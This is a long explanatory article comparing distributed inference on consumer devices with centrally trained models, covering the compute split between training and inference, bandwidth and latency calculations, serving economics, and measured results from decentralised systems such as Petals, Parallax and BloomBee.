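# Distributed inference across many devices and whether it can outpace centrally trained models

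## What training and inference each contribute to a model's ability

Distributed inference means running a trained AI model on many separate devices, such as phones, laptops, parked cars or rented gaming PCs, rather than in a single data centre. Inference is running a model to get an answer, and training is making the model in the first place. A handful of large companies train the frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date, on huge numbers of closely linked chips. Ordinary devices are far more numerous, and many stand idle for most of the day, so several companies have proposed using them for AI. Whether a large enough number of these cheap machines could eventually overtake the data centres depends on how much of a model's ability comes from training and how much from inference.

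### How a model gets its ability

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Its input and output are sequences of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. In a forward pass, the computer runs the text so far through the model's layers, multiplying by the weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Inference consists entirely of forward passes, which do not change the weights.

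Training also corrects the weights. The computer runs a forward pass on existing text and compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a small increase in each weight would have improved or worsened the prediction. These sensitivities together form the gradient, and calculating them is called the backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing. Finally, the computer changes every weight slightly in the direction that improves the prediction.

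Pretraining repeats this cycle over an enormous body of text. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million. That makes roughly 235,000 rounds of updates. Many chips share the work of each round, and they have to exchange their updates so that they all continue with the same weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives this constant exchange as the reason a training run is hard to spread out.

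Reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, has the model attempt tasks and scores each attempt. It then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Once training ends, a developer can keep the model's weights private and sell access to it, or publish them. An open-weight release lets anyone download the weights and run the model on their own machine, but not repeat the training. Alexander Long, who founded the decentralised-AI company Pluralis Research, complains in *A Third Path* (2025) that outsiders can see neither the training code nor the data for Meta's LLaMA models, and that even with both they would need millions of dollars for a new run. A home computer running an open-weight model therefore still relies on training done in somebody else's data centre.

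Suppose a thousand laptops each hold a copy of the same open-weight model. Together they can serve a thousand users at once, or process a pile of documents about a thousand times faster than one laptop could. But the probabilities behind each laptop's answer to a question are the same as if it were the only laptop, because they depend on the weights and the input text. Even ten million laptops would only produce more answers, serve more users and shorten waits, without making the model on any of them more able.

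### Two uses of extra inference

There are nevertheless ways to turn more inference into more ability. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes between *inference-at-deployment*, where a provider uses more computing to serve a user's request, and *inference-during-training*, where a developer uses more computing to get better output from a model and then trains models on that output.

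OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, is Ord's main example of the deployment case. It writes out many intermediate reasoning steps before answering. OpenAI published a chart showing that o1's accuracy on a difficult mathematics test rose with both the amount of inference per question and the amount of reinforcement learning, which is a form of training. Extra inference helps most where answers can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and the gains often flatten out after a few tenfold increases. This method also lets a user spend a thousand times more on a hard problem than on an easy one, whereas a larger pretrained model costs more to run on every problem.

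However, extra inference improves only the answer it is used for. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next hard question needs just as much computation. It also occupies machines that could have been answering other people's questions. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it, and points out that if each copy needs a hundred times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many. Likewise, the more inference a fleet of cheap devices uses for each answer, the fewer answers it can produce in a given time.

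Ord thinks the industry would therefore rely less on very large data centres. Training benefits greatly from having all its chips on one site, but a company can more easily divide inference-at-deployment among several sites, so it doesn't need to find an enormous supply of electricity in one place. More firms could supply the computing, and governments would find it harder to follow frontier development by monitoring the largest data centres.

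Ord derives this conclusion only for a scenario in which pretraining has nearly stalled and most additional computing goes into deployment. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) assumed that pretraining would stall at roughly the level of GPT-4, but by October Ord had raised that level to GPT-5. The argument also compares large sites with smaller ones. Extending it from several medium-sized data centres to phones would need further support, since a phone may not have room for the model at all.

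Inference during training is the more consequential case because its results end up in the weights. In its simplest form, a developer has a strong reasoning model write large numbers of proofs and computer programs, tests them, and adds the best to the text on which it pretrains the next model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists generating synthetic training data among the routine uses of AI tools in AI development. Reinforcement learning also depends on inference, since the model has to produce its attempts, or rollouts, before they can be scored. In *RL Post-Training on Macs*, a 2026 post from Pluralis, Miahi says that producing rollouts takes most of the time in such a run, often more than 90 per cent.

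Ord's most striking example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind described in 2017, which started from random weights and learned the board game Go without any human games. For each position, its model gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program called the model thousands of times to search possible continuations, which made it play better than the model alone. After every 25,000 games of self-play, DeepMind's software trained the model to predict, without search, the moves that the search had favoured and the eventual winners. The improved model then guided a stronger search, which produced better games to train on. Ord estimates that this loop ran about 1,160 times over 40 days and 29 million games. The final program had an Elo rating (a scale of playing strength) of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human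 players. Without search, the final model still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional, after learning only from games that inference had produced.

Most of what people ask of language models lacks Go's exact rules and undisputed winner. Ord suggests that for language models the same loop might level off quickly, need a larger model at every round, or take too long. In October 2025, Ord gave as another reason for doubt that no laboratory was yet known to have made the full loop work for language models.

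This second use still requires training. Forward passes produce the training data, but some machine must still run the backward passes and change the weights. Ord's point about data centres also doesn't apply here, because in Ord's account the main direct effect of better synthetic data would be to let companies resume scaling up pretraining, and pretraining benefits most from putting chips together.

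### What "outpace" can mean

People who say that scattered devices could outpace data centres may be comparing total computing power, results on a particular hard task, or the yearly rate at which models improve. Their claim can be true by one of these measures and false by the others.

Total computing power is the easiest way to compare training and inference, but the least informative. Inference can use more computing than training without changing what a model can do, because answering questions leaves its weights unchanged. For commercial systems, inference apparently does use more. Forethought's version of Ord's essay considers a model with a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and answers of a thousand tokens each. Inference would overtake pretraining in total computing after about ten billion answers, assuming that training and answer tokens each take the same amount of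 computing. Counting the backward pass in training raises that figure to about thirty billion.

Search added more than 2,000 rating points to AlphaGo Zero without changing its weights. On a single hard task, a modest language model given a lot of inference may likewise beat a better-trained model that answers at once. A fleet of home computers could win a mathematics contest this way but still be weaker at writing, judgement and other tasks where answers are hard to check.

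Whether AI in general gets better sooner depends on the rate of improvement, and sustaining that rate takes much more inference than a one-time gain. Ord offers a rule of thumb, while warning against relying on it too heavily, that each order of magnitude of extra inference is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra pretraining. A hundredfold increase in inference would then equal about 25 times more pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year, so the increase would be worth two years of growth. That gain is substantial but happens only once. To keep up with the frontier using the same weights, the devices would then have to increase their inference per question about tenfold every year, and they would soon reach diminishing returns. The owners of frontier models can also apply extra inference to their own, better weights. Distributed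 inference could raise the rate of improvement for longer only if its output were used in training.

### Scattered machines and scattered owners

Writers on the subject also conflate where the machines are with who owns them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose calling training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community supplies the machines and no central body coordinates them. Their examples are xAI's Grok 3, trained by one company in one place; OpenAI's GPT-4.5, trained by one company in several places; and INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained with contributors on different continents. Usage has not settled, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies "decentralized" to a hypothetical training run across a dozen giant sites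 that a single company could own.

A company with a dozen sites can lay its own cables between them and trust its own machines. When training is spread across machines with many owners, as Pluralis' *Overview* of its training system explains, a participant can disconnect in the middle of a step, the standard software fails because it assumes a single administrator, and some participants may join to do damage. Pluralis had not yet built a defence against such participants. For inference, the companies in Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* would use machines that belong to individuals, and it is not yet clear that they can make a profit. If cars were used, the manufacturer would direct hardware that drivers have paid for. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says idling Tesla cars could create massive 100-million-vehicle strong computer* points out that drivers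 would want something in return for the electricity and the wear.

In Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Elon Musk suggests that Teslas that are not being driven could form "a giant distributed inference fleet", perhaps reaching 100 gigawatts one day, with power and cooling already provided. He was describing total computing power, and did not say that the fleet would make models more able. On the same call, he said that Grok, the large model from his company xAI, could not possibly fit in a car.

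Pluralis has the more ambitious aim of changing who makes the models. Miahi writes of training the strongest models on "hardware people already own", and the company has tested part of this idea by having Macs in four countries produce the rollouts while a data-centre chip did the training. Long thinks volunteers will never supply the computing that a frontier model needs, so he wants to compensate contributors with a share in the model. The model would stay divided among them so that nobody could obtain a complete copy.

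Epoch AI considers training over the internet technically feasible even at frontier scale, with some loss of efficiency, but thinks the projects attempting it are unlikely to gather enough computing power to reach that scale this decade. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to keep their lead, and add that those companies can quickly adopt any decentralised training technique that proves better than their own.

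## Calculations: why training machines sit together and inference machines need not

The efficiency lost by training over the internet depends mainly on how much data the machines have to send one another. This loss can be estimated from the size of the model and the speed of the connection.

### The argument for a single site

The common view that training has to stay in one place while inference can go anywhere rests on five premises:

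1. In every round of training, each machine needs the updates from all the others before it can continue.
2. For a large model, these updates are too big for anything but very fast links.
3. Links that fast exist only within a single site, so the chips have to stand together.
4. The other inputs to training (power, data, secret weights, staff and capital) have to come to the same site.
5. Machines that run inference have nothing to exchange, so they can stand anywhere.

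Premises 1 and 2 are roughly right for machines in people's homes. Premise 3 is wrong for a company that can lay its own cable. Premise 4 is wrong because machines with the same owner don't have to be in the same place. Premise 5 is right only if the whole model fits on one machine.

### Training over home connections

The simplest way to split training across machines is data parallelism. Each machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of each batch of text. The machines then add their gradients together, so all the copies receive the same update.

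*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives the minimum size of this exchange by counting messages. With N machines, none can have the complete total for a given weight until N − 1 messages have passed between them. The other N − 1 machines then each need a message with the result. The total is 2(N − 1) messages, or just under two per machine, for every weight in the model. Adding more machines therefore doesn't reduce how much each one has to send.

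In December 2025, Epoch AI worked out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, with its 671 billion weights and 235,000 updates, over a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps):

- 2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits per update
- 43 trillion bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update
- 8 days × 235,000 updates ≈ 5,000 years

The arithmetic would take almost no time by comparison. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and training takes about six operations per weight used, so a batch of 63 million tokens needs about 14 billion billion operations. Ten thousand gaming GPUs (the graphics chips that also do most AI arithmetic), each managing 100 trillion operations a second, would finish a batch in 14 seconds, but the exchange would then take eight days.

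Epoch AI finds that if ten minutes per exchange is tolerable, the largest model that home machines could train this way has about 600 million weights, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's size. It estimates that an office connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) could exchange the updates for a model with about 600 million weights in under a second, but that connection would still be far too slow for a frontier model.

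Some of the assumptions are easy to improve on. Rounding the updates to 8 bits would reduce 5,000 years to about 1,300, and a gigabit upload would reduce that to about 80 years. Closing the rest of the gap requires low-communication training, which relaxes premise 1 by letting machines work through many batches between exchanges. However, the calculation understates the difficulty for home machines because it ignores memory. A full copy of DeepSeek-V3 takes 671 gigabytes (GB) even at one byte per weight, while the best gaming GPUs have 32 GB.

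### Several sites with one owner

Data centres avoid the problem with much faster links. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's newest sites, called Fairwater, where racks of up to 72 GPUs are connected at 1.8 terabytes per second within a rack and 800 Gbps between racks. One 800 Gbps link would carry DeepSeek-V3's 43 trillion bits in 54 seconds, and since many GPUs share each copy of the model, each has to send only a fraction of that. Microsoft also gives the speed of light as a reason for packing the chips tightly, and it built the Atlanta site on two storeys to shorten the cables.

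But Microsoft adds that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. It has connected Atlanta to a sister site in Wisconsin through a dedicated optical network, and says it added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft is describing its own product and gives no measured training speed, but its statements show that it is planning for several sites despite having strong reasons to keep its chips together.

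Epoch AI has estimated the cost of going much further. Its hypothetical training run is spread across 23 sites near American gas plants with spare capacity, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fibre. The run uses 10 gigawatts of power, about as much as all the Nvidia AI chips in existence at the end of 2024. The model has 72 trillion weights and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, or 1.8 million updates. For the run to finish in 100 days, each update can take no more than 4.8 seconds.

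Epoch AI allows the exchange between sites to add at most 5 per cent to this, or about a quarter of a second. Light takes 24 milliseconds (ms) to travel 4,800 km through fibre, so distance uses only a tenth of the allowance. Transmitting the updates takes most of the rest and requires a connection of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 100 million times the home upload speed. Laying the fibre would cost about $290 million, and the switches another $120 million. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build and the racks of chips $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1 per cent to construction costs.

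This design exists only on paper. Epoch AI assumes that engineers have already solved how to coordinate millions of chips within the sites, and it extrapolates the batch size from much smaller training runs. A network this long also has more points of failure. Still, the calculation is enough to reject premise 3. The exchange needs a great deal of bandwidth (data per second), but money can buy that bandwidth over thousands of kilometres. A company spending $240 billion on a training cluster can afford another $410 million for cables, while the owners of ten thousand gaming PCs can't.

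### Which inputs need one site

Under premise 4, chips are one of the inputs that would be gathered in one place. The table shows which inputs must be in the same place and which only need the same owner.

| Input | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing one copy of the model | One site | They exchange results several times in every layer |
| Groups of chips with a copy each | One owner, in practice | They exchange updates once per batch, over links that somebody has to pay for |
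| Power | Neither | Several smaller supplies are easier to find than one huge one |
| Training data | One owner | Developers keep it secret, but can copy it to any site |
| Secret weights | One owner | Anyone who holds a full copy can leak or use it |
| Staff | Neither | Each site needs its own builders and technicians |
| Capital | Neither | Many investors can contribute, though lenders prefer large, established companies |

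Power is the main reason to use several sites. According to Epoch AI, the head of NextEra, America's largest utility, said that some locations could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also worry that an AI company might go bankrupt and leave them with a power line that has no customer, so they prefer several smaller contracts in different regions.

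Training data is easy to move. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes at roughly four bytes a token, and under data parallelism each machine needs only its own share. Few organisations have such data because developers keep it secret. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) notes that no leading laboratory publishes the training data for its frontier models. Developers regard the data as a competitive advantage, some of it is licensed or contains personal information, and publishing it could expose them to lawsuits.

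Secrecy matters even more for the weights, because it restricts inference as well as training. A company can't put a closed model on strangers' PCs without risking that someone will copy it. So however fast home hardware becomes, volunteer networks will mostly run open-weight models, unless the owner of a better closed model finds a way to protect it.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power, because several sites require several sets of permits, more complicated software and a search for skilled workers in each region. A single cluster can also run any future training method, including one that needs more communication than today's. Epoch AI expects companies to use several sites anyway when they need more than 10 gigawatts.

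### One gaming GPU

For inference, the corresponding calculation starts with memory. To produce one token, a GPU has to fetch every weight that it will use from memory into its processing cores. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the time per token in the simplest case as the larger of two numbers: the time to fetch the weights and the time to do the arithmetic. When a GPU serves a single user, fetching takes far longer, so that

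tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

A model's active weights are those it uses for a given token. In a dense model, all weights are active. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight mixture-of-experts models: Flash, with 284 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active, and Pro, with 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active.

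Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming GPU, has 32 GB of memory with a bandwidth of up to 1.8 terabytes per second, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review*. If developers compress the weights to 4 bits, or half a byte, the formula gives the following:

| Model | Memory for all weights | Cards needed to hold them | Active weights | Ceiling if one card could hold the model |
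|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 30 billion weights | 15 GB | 1 | 15 GB | 120 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 GB | 5 | 6.5 GB | 277 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 800 GB | 25 | 24.5 GB | 73 tokens/s |

Real speeds will be lower. Erdil assumes that a GPU sustains about 75 per cent of its stated memory bandwidth, which would bring the 30-billion-weight model down to 90 tokens per second. That is still much faster than people read. The card is fast enough even for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but has only a twenty-fifth of the memory that model needs. Mixture-of-experts designs widen the gap between speed and memory, because they use only a small share of their weights for each token but must keep all of them in memory.

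Long conversations lower the ceiling further, because the GPU also has to store and reread data on every earlier token. Erdil puts this data at about 360 kilobytes per token for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights. After 100,000 tokens it takes up 36 GB, more than the RTX 5090's entire memory. DeepSeek-V3 stores it in a format that takes about a sixth of the space.

Where the model does fit, premise 5 holds without qualification. Erdil notes that copies of a model have no gradient to share during inference, so they need no communication beyond sending each request to one of them. It therefore makes no difference whether the cards are side by side or on different continents.

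### One model across ten homes

Pipeline parallelism divides a model that is too big for one card by layers, so that the first computer runs the first few layers and passes the result to the second, and so on. Erdil finds little use for it in inference within a data centre, since separate copies of the model do the same job with less communication. The exception is a model that doesn't fit in memory, which is the usual situation at home.

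If ten homes each hold a tenth of the layers and every hop between them takes 50 ms, including the hop back to the start, a token takes 10 × 50 = 500 ms, so the user gets two tokens per second. Faster GPUs would hardly help. The model needs each token to compute the next, so all ten hops must finish before work on the next token can start.

Two tokens per second is slow even for conversation. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, providers once aimed for about ten, roughly human reading speed, but reasoning models and agents have made that target obsolete. At two tokens per second, a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers would take nearly an hour and a half to start its answer.

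Bandwidth is much less of a problem in inference than in training. For each token, one home sends the next a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 160,000 bits, which a 60 Mbps upload can send in less than 3 ms. Nearly all of the 50 ms is latency, the delay before even the shortest message arrives.

Each computer spends most of the delay waiting, so it can process other people's requests in the meantime. If it needs 5 ms to run its own layers, it is idle for 545 of the 550 ms that a token now takes to go round. With 110 requests in circulation, every computer is always busy and the ten homes together produce 200 tokens per second, though each user still gets just under two. The pipeline therefore suits work made up of many separate attempts, but is a poor way to produce one long chain of reasoning.

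Bandwidth does limit total throughput. At 160,000 bits per token, a 60 Mbps upload can pass on no more than 375 tokens per second, however many requests are waiting. Limited bandwidth also slows long prompts. The computers can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, but a 10,000-token prompt takes about 27 seconds to leave each house. The homes can overlap these delays by sending the prompt on in small pieces, but the user still waits at least that long for the first word of the answer.

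Speculative decoding can speed up generation for a single user. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. A correction step leaves the output probabilities exactly as they would have been without drafting. Erdil estimates that this roughly doubles the speed in data centres. If each drafted token has an 80 per cent chance of being accepted, Erdil's formula gives a little over four tokens per trip for drafts of eight. The ten homes would then manage about eight tokens per second, before counting the extra data on each hop. Longer drafts would add little, because the average at that acceptance rate cannot exceed five tokens per trip.

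Data centres serve large models quickly by dividing each layer among many GPUs, which all fetch and multiply their part of the weights at once. This is much harder over the internet because the GPUs must exchange data within every layer. Erdil models four exchanges per layer, or 320 per token for a model with 80 layers. These take about 3 ms in total inside a server, at about 10 microseconds each, but would take 16 seconds over the internet at 50 ms each. Erdil finds that latency limits speed even in data centres. The fastest possible arrangement for Llama 3 70B, Meta's model with 70 billion weights, uses 24 closely linked H100s (Nvidia's data-centre GPU) and reaches 189 tokens per second. Adding more GPUs would make it slower because the exchanges would take longer.

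So a large model that has to answer quickly also needs its chips close together during inference, but it needs fewer of them than training does. Erdil's fast arrangements mostly use between a dozen and a few hundred GPUs, which fit easily in one building, and any number of these groups can run without exchanging data with each other.

### Why data centres are cheaper per token

A GPU that serves one user spends nearly all its time fetching weights, and its processing cores are mostly idle. If several requests arrive together, the GPU can batch them, fetching each weight once and using it for all of them. Up to a certain number of requests, batching adds almost no time.

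Erdil gives that number as

best batch size = bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

An H100 with two-byte weights spends as long on arithmetic as on fetching the weights when it handles about 300 requests at once. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, so further requests slow everyone down without reducing the cost per token. Compressing the weights lowers the number because they take less time to fetch. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) calculates that at 4 bits an H100 needs 148 simultaneous users to keep its cores busy and an RTX 5090, a gaming card, needs 117. With one user, the RTX 5090 therefore does less than 1 per cent of the arithmetic it could.

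Mixture-of-experts models need far more simultaneous users, because each expert processes only a few of the requests in a batch. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. That multiplies the required number of users by 32, to about 4,700 per H100. Yuan and Long point out that a server with eight such GPUs doesn't have enough memory for even half that many conversations. DeepSeek solves this by spreading the experts over 144 GPUs, so that each expert receives requests from thousands of users.

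Measurements confirm that the effect is large. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), a server with four AMD accelerators produced 89 tokens per second for one client and 1,327 in total for 64. Total output rose 15-fold, while each client's speed fell fourfold, to about 21 tokens per second. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the cost per token fell 2.6-fold as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48.

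Yuan and Long calculate what this means for the cost of running DeepSeek-R1, spreading the hardware's purchase price over two years of continuous use. A server with eight H100s, serving sixteen users at 17 tokens per second each, costs about $21 per million tokens. A cluster of 96 GPUs costs $0.26, or one eightieth as much. The gap depends on their assumptions. If a hundred users shared the small server at 6 tokens per second each, its cost would fall to $9.41, and the cluster costs $0.26 only if thousands of people use it around the clock. Yuan and Long are also arguing for a rival accelerator card, the Skymizer HTX-301, so a poor result for small GPU servers helps their case. But the cluster would still be cheaper if the gap were several times smaller.

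Even if home hardware is already paid for, the cost of electricity isn't negligible. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists a maximum power of 575 watts. At Yuan and Long's price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the card uses 11.5 cents of electricity an hour. In that time it can produce at most 432,000 tokens for one user from the 30-billion-weight model, so the electricity costs about 27 cents per million tokens. That is about the same as the full cost, including hardware, of running a model 22 times larger on the big cluster. The card would probably draw less than its maximum power while its cores wait for memory, but it would also run slower than its theoretical speed.

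Home cards can batch requests too. The 30-billion-weight model leaves about half of the RTX 5090's memory free for other users' conversations, and processing sixteen requests at a time would cut the electricity per token to a small fraction. But a network has to attract enough people who want the same model at the same moment, then send their requests to a few full machines rather than to many idle ones, which conflicts somewhat with the aim of using everybody's hardware. Batching is easier for reinforcement learning rollouts, because a developer can ask one card for dozens of attempts at once and nobody is waiting for any of them.

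### How much the limits depend on assumptions

Calculations of this kind are less certain than they look. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the largest training run that data movement would permit, even in the best data centres. For a three-month run on H100s, they found that the chips would start to spend much of their time waiting for data at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), about 100 times the largest run at the time. At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP they found a "latency wall", beyond which adding more chips would not help.

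The wall comes from the minimum time each update takes. The model has 100 blocks of two layers, and each update passes through every layer forwards and then backwards, in 400 sequential steps. At 9 microseconds per step, an update takes at least 3.6 ms, so three months leave time for about 2.2 billion updates. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model trains on nearly 9,000 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight, so that is enough to train 440 trillion weights. At six operations per weight per token, the whole run takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

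The result varies with the square of the batch size and the inverse square of the latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that useful batch sizes grow slowly as models get bigger. When they used a faster rate that DeepSeek's researchers had reported, the point at which chips start to wait rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They considered that optimistic, and called the growth of batch sizes a crucial question that few people had studied. Epoch AI's later plan for 23 sites uses 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is above their original threshold, and batches 275 times the size of theirs.

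For home computers, the same formula gives a lower wall of about 7 × 10²³ FLOP if all 400 steps involve a 50 ms hop over the internet. That is several hundred times below Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run known in 2025. Using DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens instead of 4 million would raise the wall to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, within a factor of three of Grok 4. Under data parallelism, where machines communicate only once per update, a 100 ms delay would add less than seven hours to DeepSeek-V3's entire training. Bandwidth would then be the obstacle, as in the 5,000-year calculation.

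Each of these figures shows the effect of distance, in years of waiting, kilometres of fibre or idle chips, for one way of dividing the work. They don't prove that distant machines can't train a frontier model, because the figures would be different for a method that exchanges less data or exchanges it less often.

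## System tests: running models on scattered computers

Engineers have built two kinds of system for running models on scattered computers. A split-model system uses pipeline parallelism, dividing the layers of a large model among several devices. In a whole-model system, every device holds a complete copy of a smaller model and answers requests by itself. Tests of split-model systems mostly measure how much the network slows them down. Whole-model systems avoid that slowdown, so their designers concentrate on assigning work to machines that join and leave.

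### Petals: one large model among volunteers

*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) lets volunteers run BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights, over the internet. At 16 bits per weight, BLOOM takes up 352 GB, so 44 gaming cards with 8 GB each are needed to hold it. Compressing the weights to 8 bits halved the number of cards and therefore the number of hops between them. The user's own computer converts the text into lists of numbers, chooses the fastest chain of servers that covers all the layers, and picks each new token from the chain's output.

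At the time, someone with a single GPU could use offloading instead, which keeps the weights in ordinary memory and copies each layer to the GPU when it is needed. For BLOOM, the copying alone took at least 5.5 seconds per token.

A year later, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues published a fuller set of measurements in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023). The table gives BLOOM's speed in tokens per second, for one user generating text and for a batch job that reads 64 short texts without generating any. The A100 is the Nvidia data-centre GPU that preceded the H100.

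| Set-up | One user, generating | Batch, reading |
|---|---|---|
| Three A100s inside one server | 2.46 | 280 |
| Three A100s in separate servers, 1 Gbps, round trip under 5 ms | 1.71 | 254 |
| The same at 100 Mbps | 1.66 | 182 |
| The same at 100 Mbps, round trip 100 ms | 1.23 | 112 |
| 14 real servers in Europe and North America | 0.83 | 179 |
| Offloading on one A100 (calculated maximum) | 0.18 | 170 |

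The 14 real servers were personal and university machines with gaming and workstation cards, on connections of 100 to 1,000 Mbps.

For a single user, cutting bandwidth tenfold made almost no difference. A longer round trip added 0.2 seconds to each token with three servers and nearly a second with twelve. This fits the earlier calculation that latency and the number of hops set the speed of a split model. As the same calculation implied, the machines had time to spare for other users. When eight people used a twelve-server network at once, each lost only about 20 per cent of their speed.

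The scattered machines reached a third of the single server's speed for one user and almost two thirds in the batch job. But one good GPU with offloading could in theory have done the batch job nearly as fast, so pooling 14 machines gained little for that job.

The server with three A100s is the closest these tests come to a data centre, but it is a poor substitute because its GPUs ran the layers in turn instead of splitting each layer between them. Borzunov and colleagues also measured a server with eight A100s in 2022, which produced about 4 tokens per second for one user and 100 for a batch of 32. All of these speeds are slow by current standards.

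### Parallax: deciding which card holds which layers

Petals uses a simple rule to assign layers one server at a time. *PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves fast cards waiting for slow ones. Before any request arrives, its system places copies of the model so that each copy spans as few machines as possible, all in the same region, and gives the faster cards more layers. For each request, it looks up every card's current speed and the delays between cards, which the machines republish every second or two, and picks the quickest chain of cards. A chain can combine layers from different copies.

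Tong and colleagues tested Parallax on five machines with RTX 5090s and two with RTX 4090s. They ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, on requests from logs of real ChatGPT conversations. Their only baseline was HexGen, an earlier decentralised system. Parallax handled 1.58 times as many requests per second as HexGen on average, and 3.6 times as many at best (0.40 against 0.11). They also report lower delays, such as 37.6 ms per request instead of 69.7 ms, but the unit is probably seconds, because none of these cards could generate a whole answer that quickly.

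Tong and colleagues refer to "real volunteer nodes" in their abstract, but the machines were in several data centres about 10 ms apart. They did not compare Parallax with a single well-connected cluster, or with the simpler option of running a full copy of the model on each card. They ran the model at 16 and 8 bits per weight, where it needs 64 or 32 GB and has to be split. At 4 bits it needs 16 GB, so each of the seven cards could have held its own copy and answered requests without using the network. Parallax's lead was already smaller at 8 bits than at 16, with 0.43 requests per second against 0.33 in one 8-bit test.

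### BloomBee: sending less over slow links

*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents BloomBee, a version of Petals adapted to slow home connections. It is designed to maximize total output rather than reply quickly to any one user. In the main test, three RTX 5090s each hold a third of LLaMA-30B, an older Meta model, and process 32 requests together.

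The BloomBee paper first measures how much of the running time goes to data transfer. When the Petals software ran on three machines with a 45 Gbps data-centre link, data transfer took 18 per cent of the time. With the machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, it took 57 per cent. Because the software was the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the network. It doesn't show how BloomBee would compare with a commercial data centre, which would also have better GPUs and software and much larger batches.

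BloomBee has three main ways to reduce this delay. The simplest is to split the 32 requests into two groups of 16, so a GPU can work on one group while the other group's results are travelling.

BloomBee also compresses the results themselves. Each is a 16-bit number with one bit for its sign, five for its rough size and ten for its exact digits. BloomBee splits each number into two bytes. The first holds the sign, the size and the two leading digits, and it takes few different values because many of the numbers are of similar size. The second holds the other eight digits, which look almost random. BloomBee groups the first bytes together and the second bytes together, then applies a standard compressor that gives common values shorter codes. The receiving computer reverses these steps to recover exactly the same numbers. On data from LLaMA-13B, this reduced the volume to 46 per cent of its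 original size, compared with 69 per cent for the standard compressor alone. In the main test with LLaMA-30B, it reduced the volume by only a quarter.

The third method is speculative decoding. Over the internet, every drafted token adds to the data on every hop, so BloomBee discards most of them early:

1. A small model on the user's computer proposes a tree of possible continuations.
2. The first computer in the chain runs its layers on all of them.
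3. A small classifier on that computer estimates which candidates the full model would accept, and drops the rest.
4. The remaining computers process only the survivors.
5. The user's computer keeps the accepted tokens and tells the others which ones to delete when it sends the next request.

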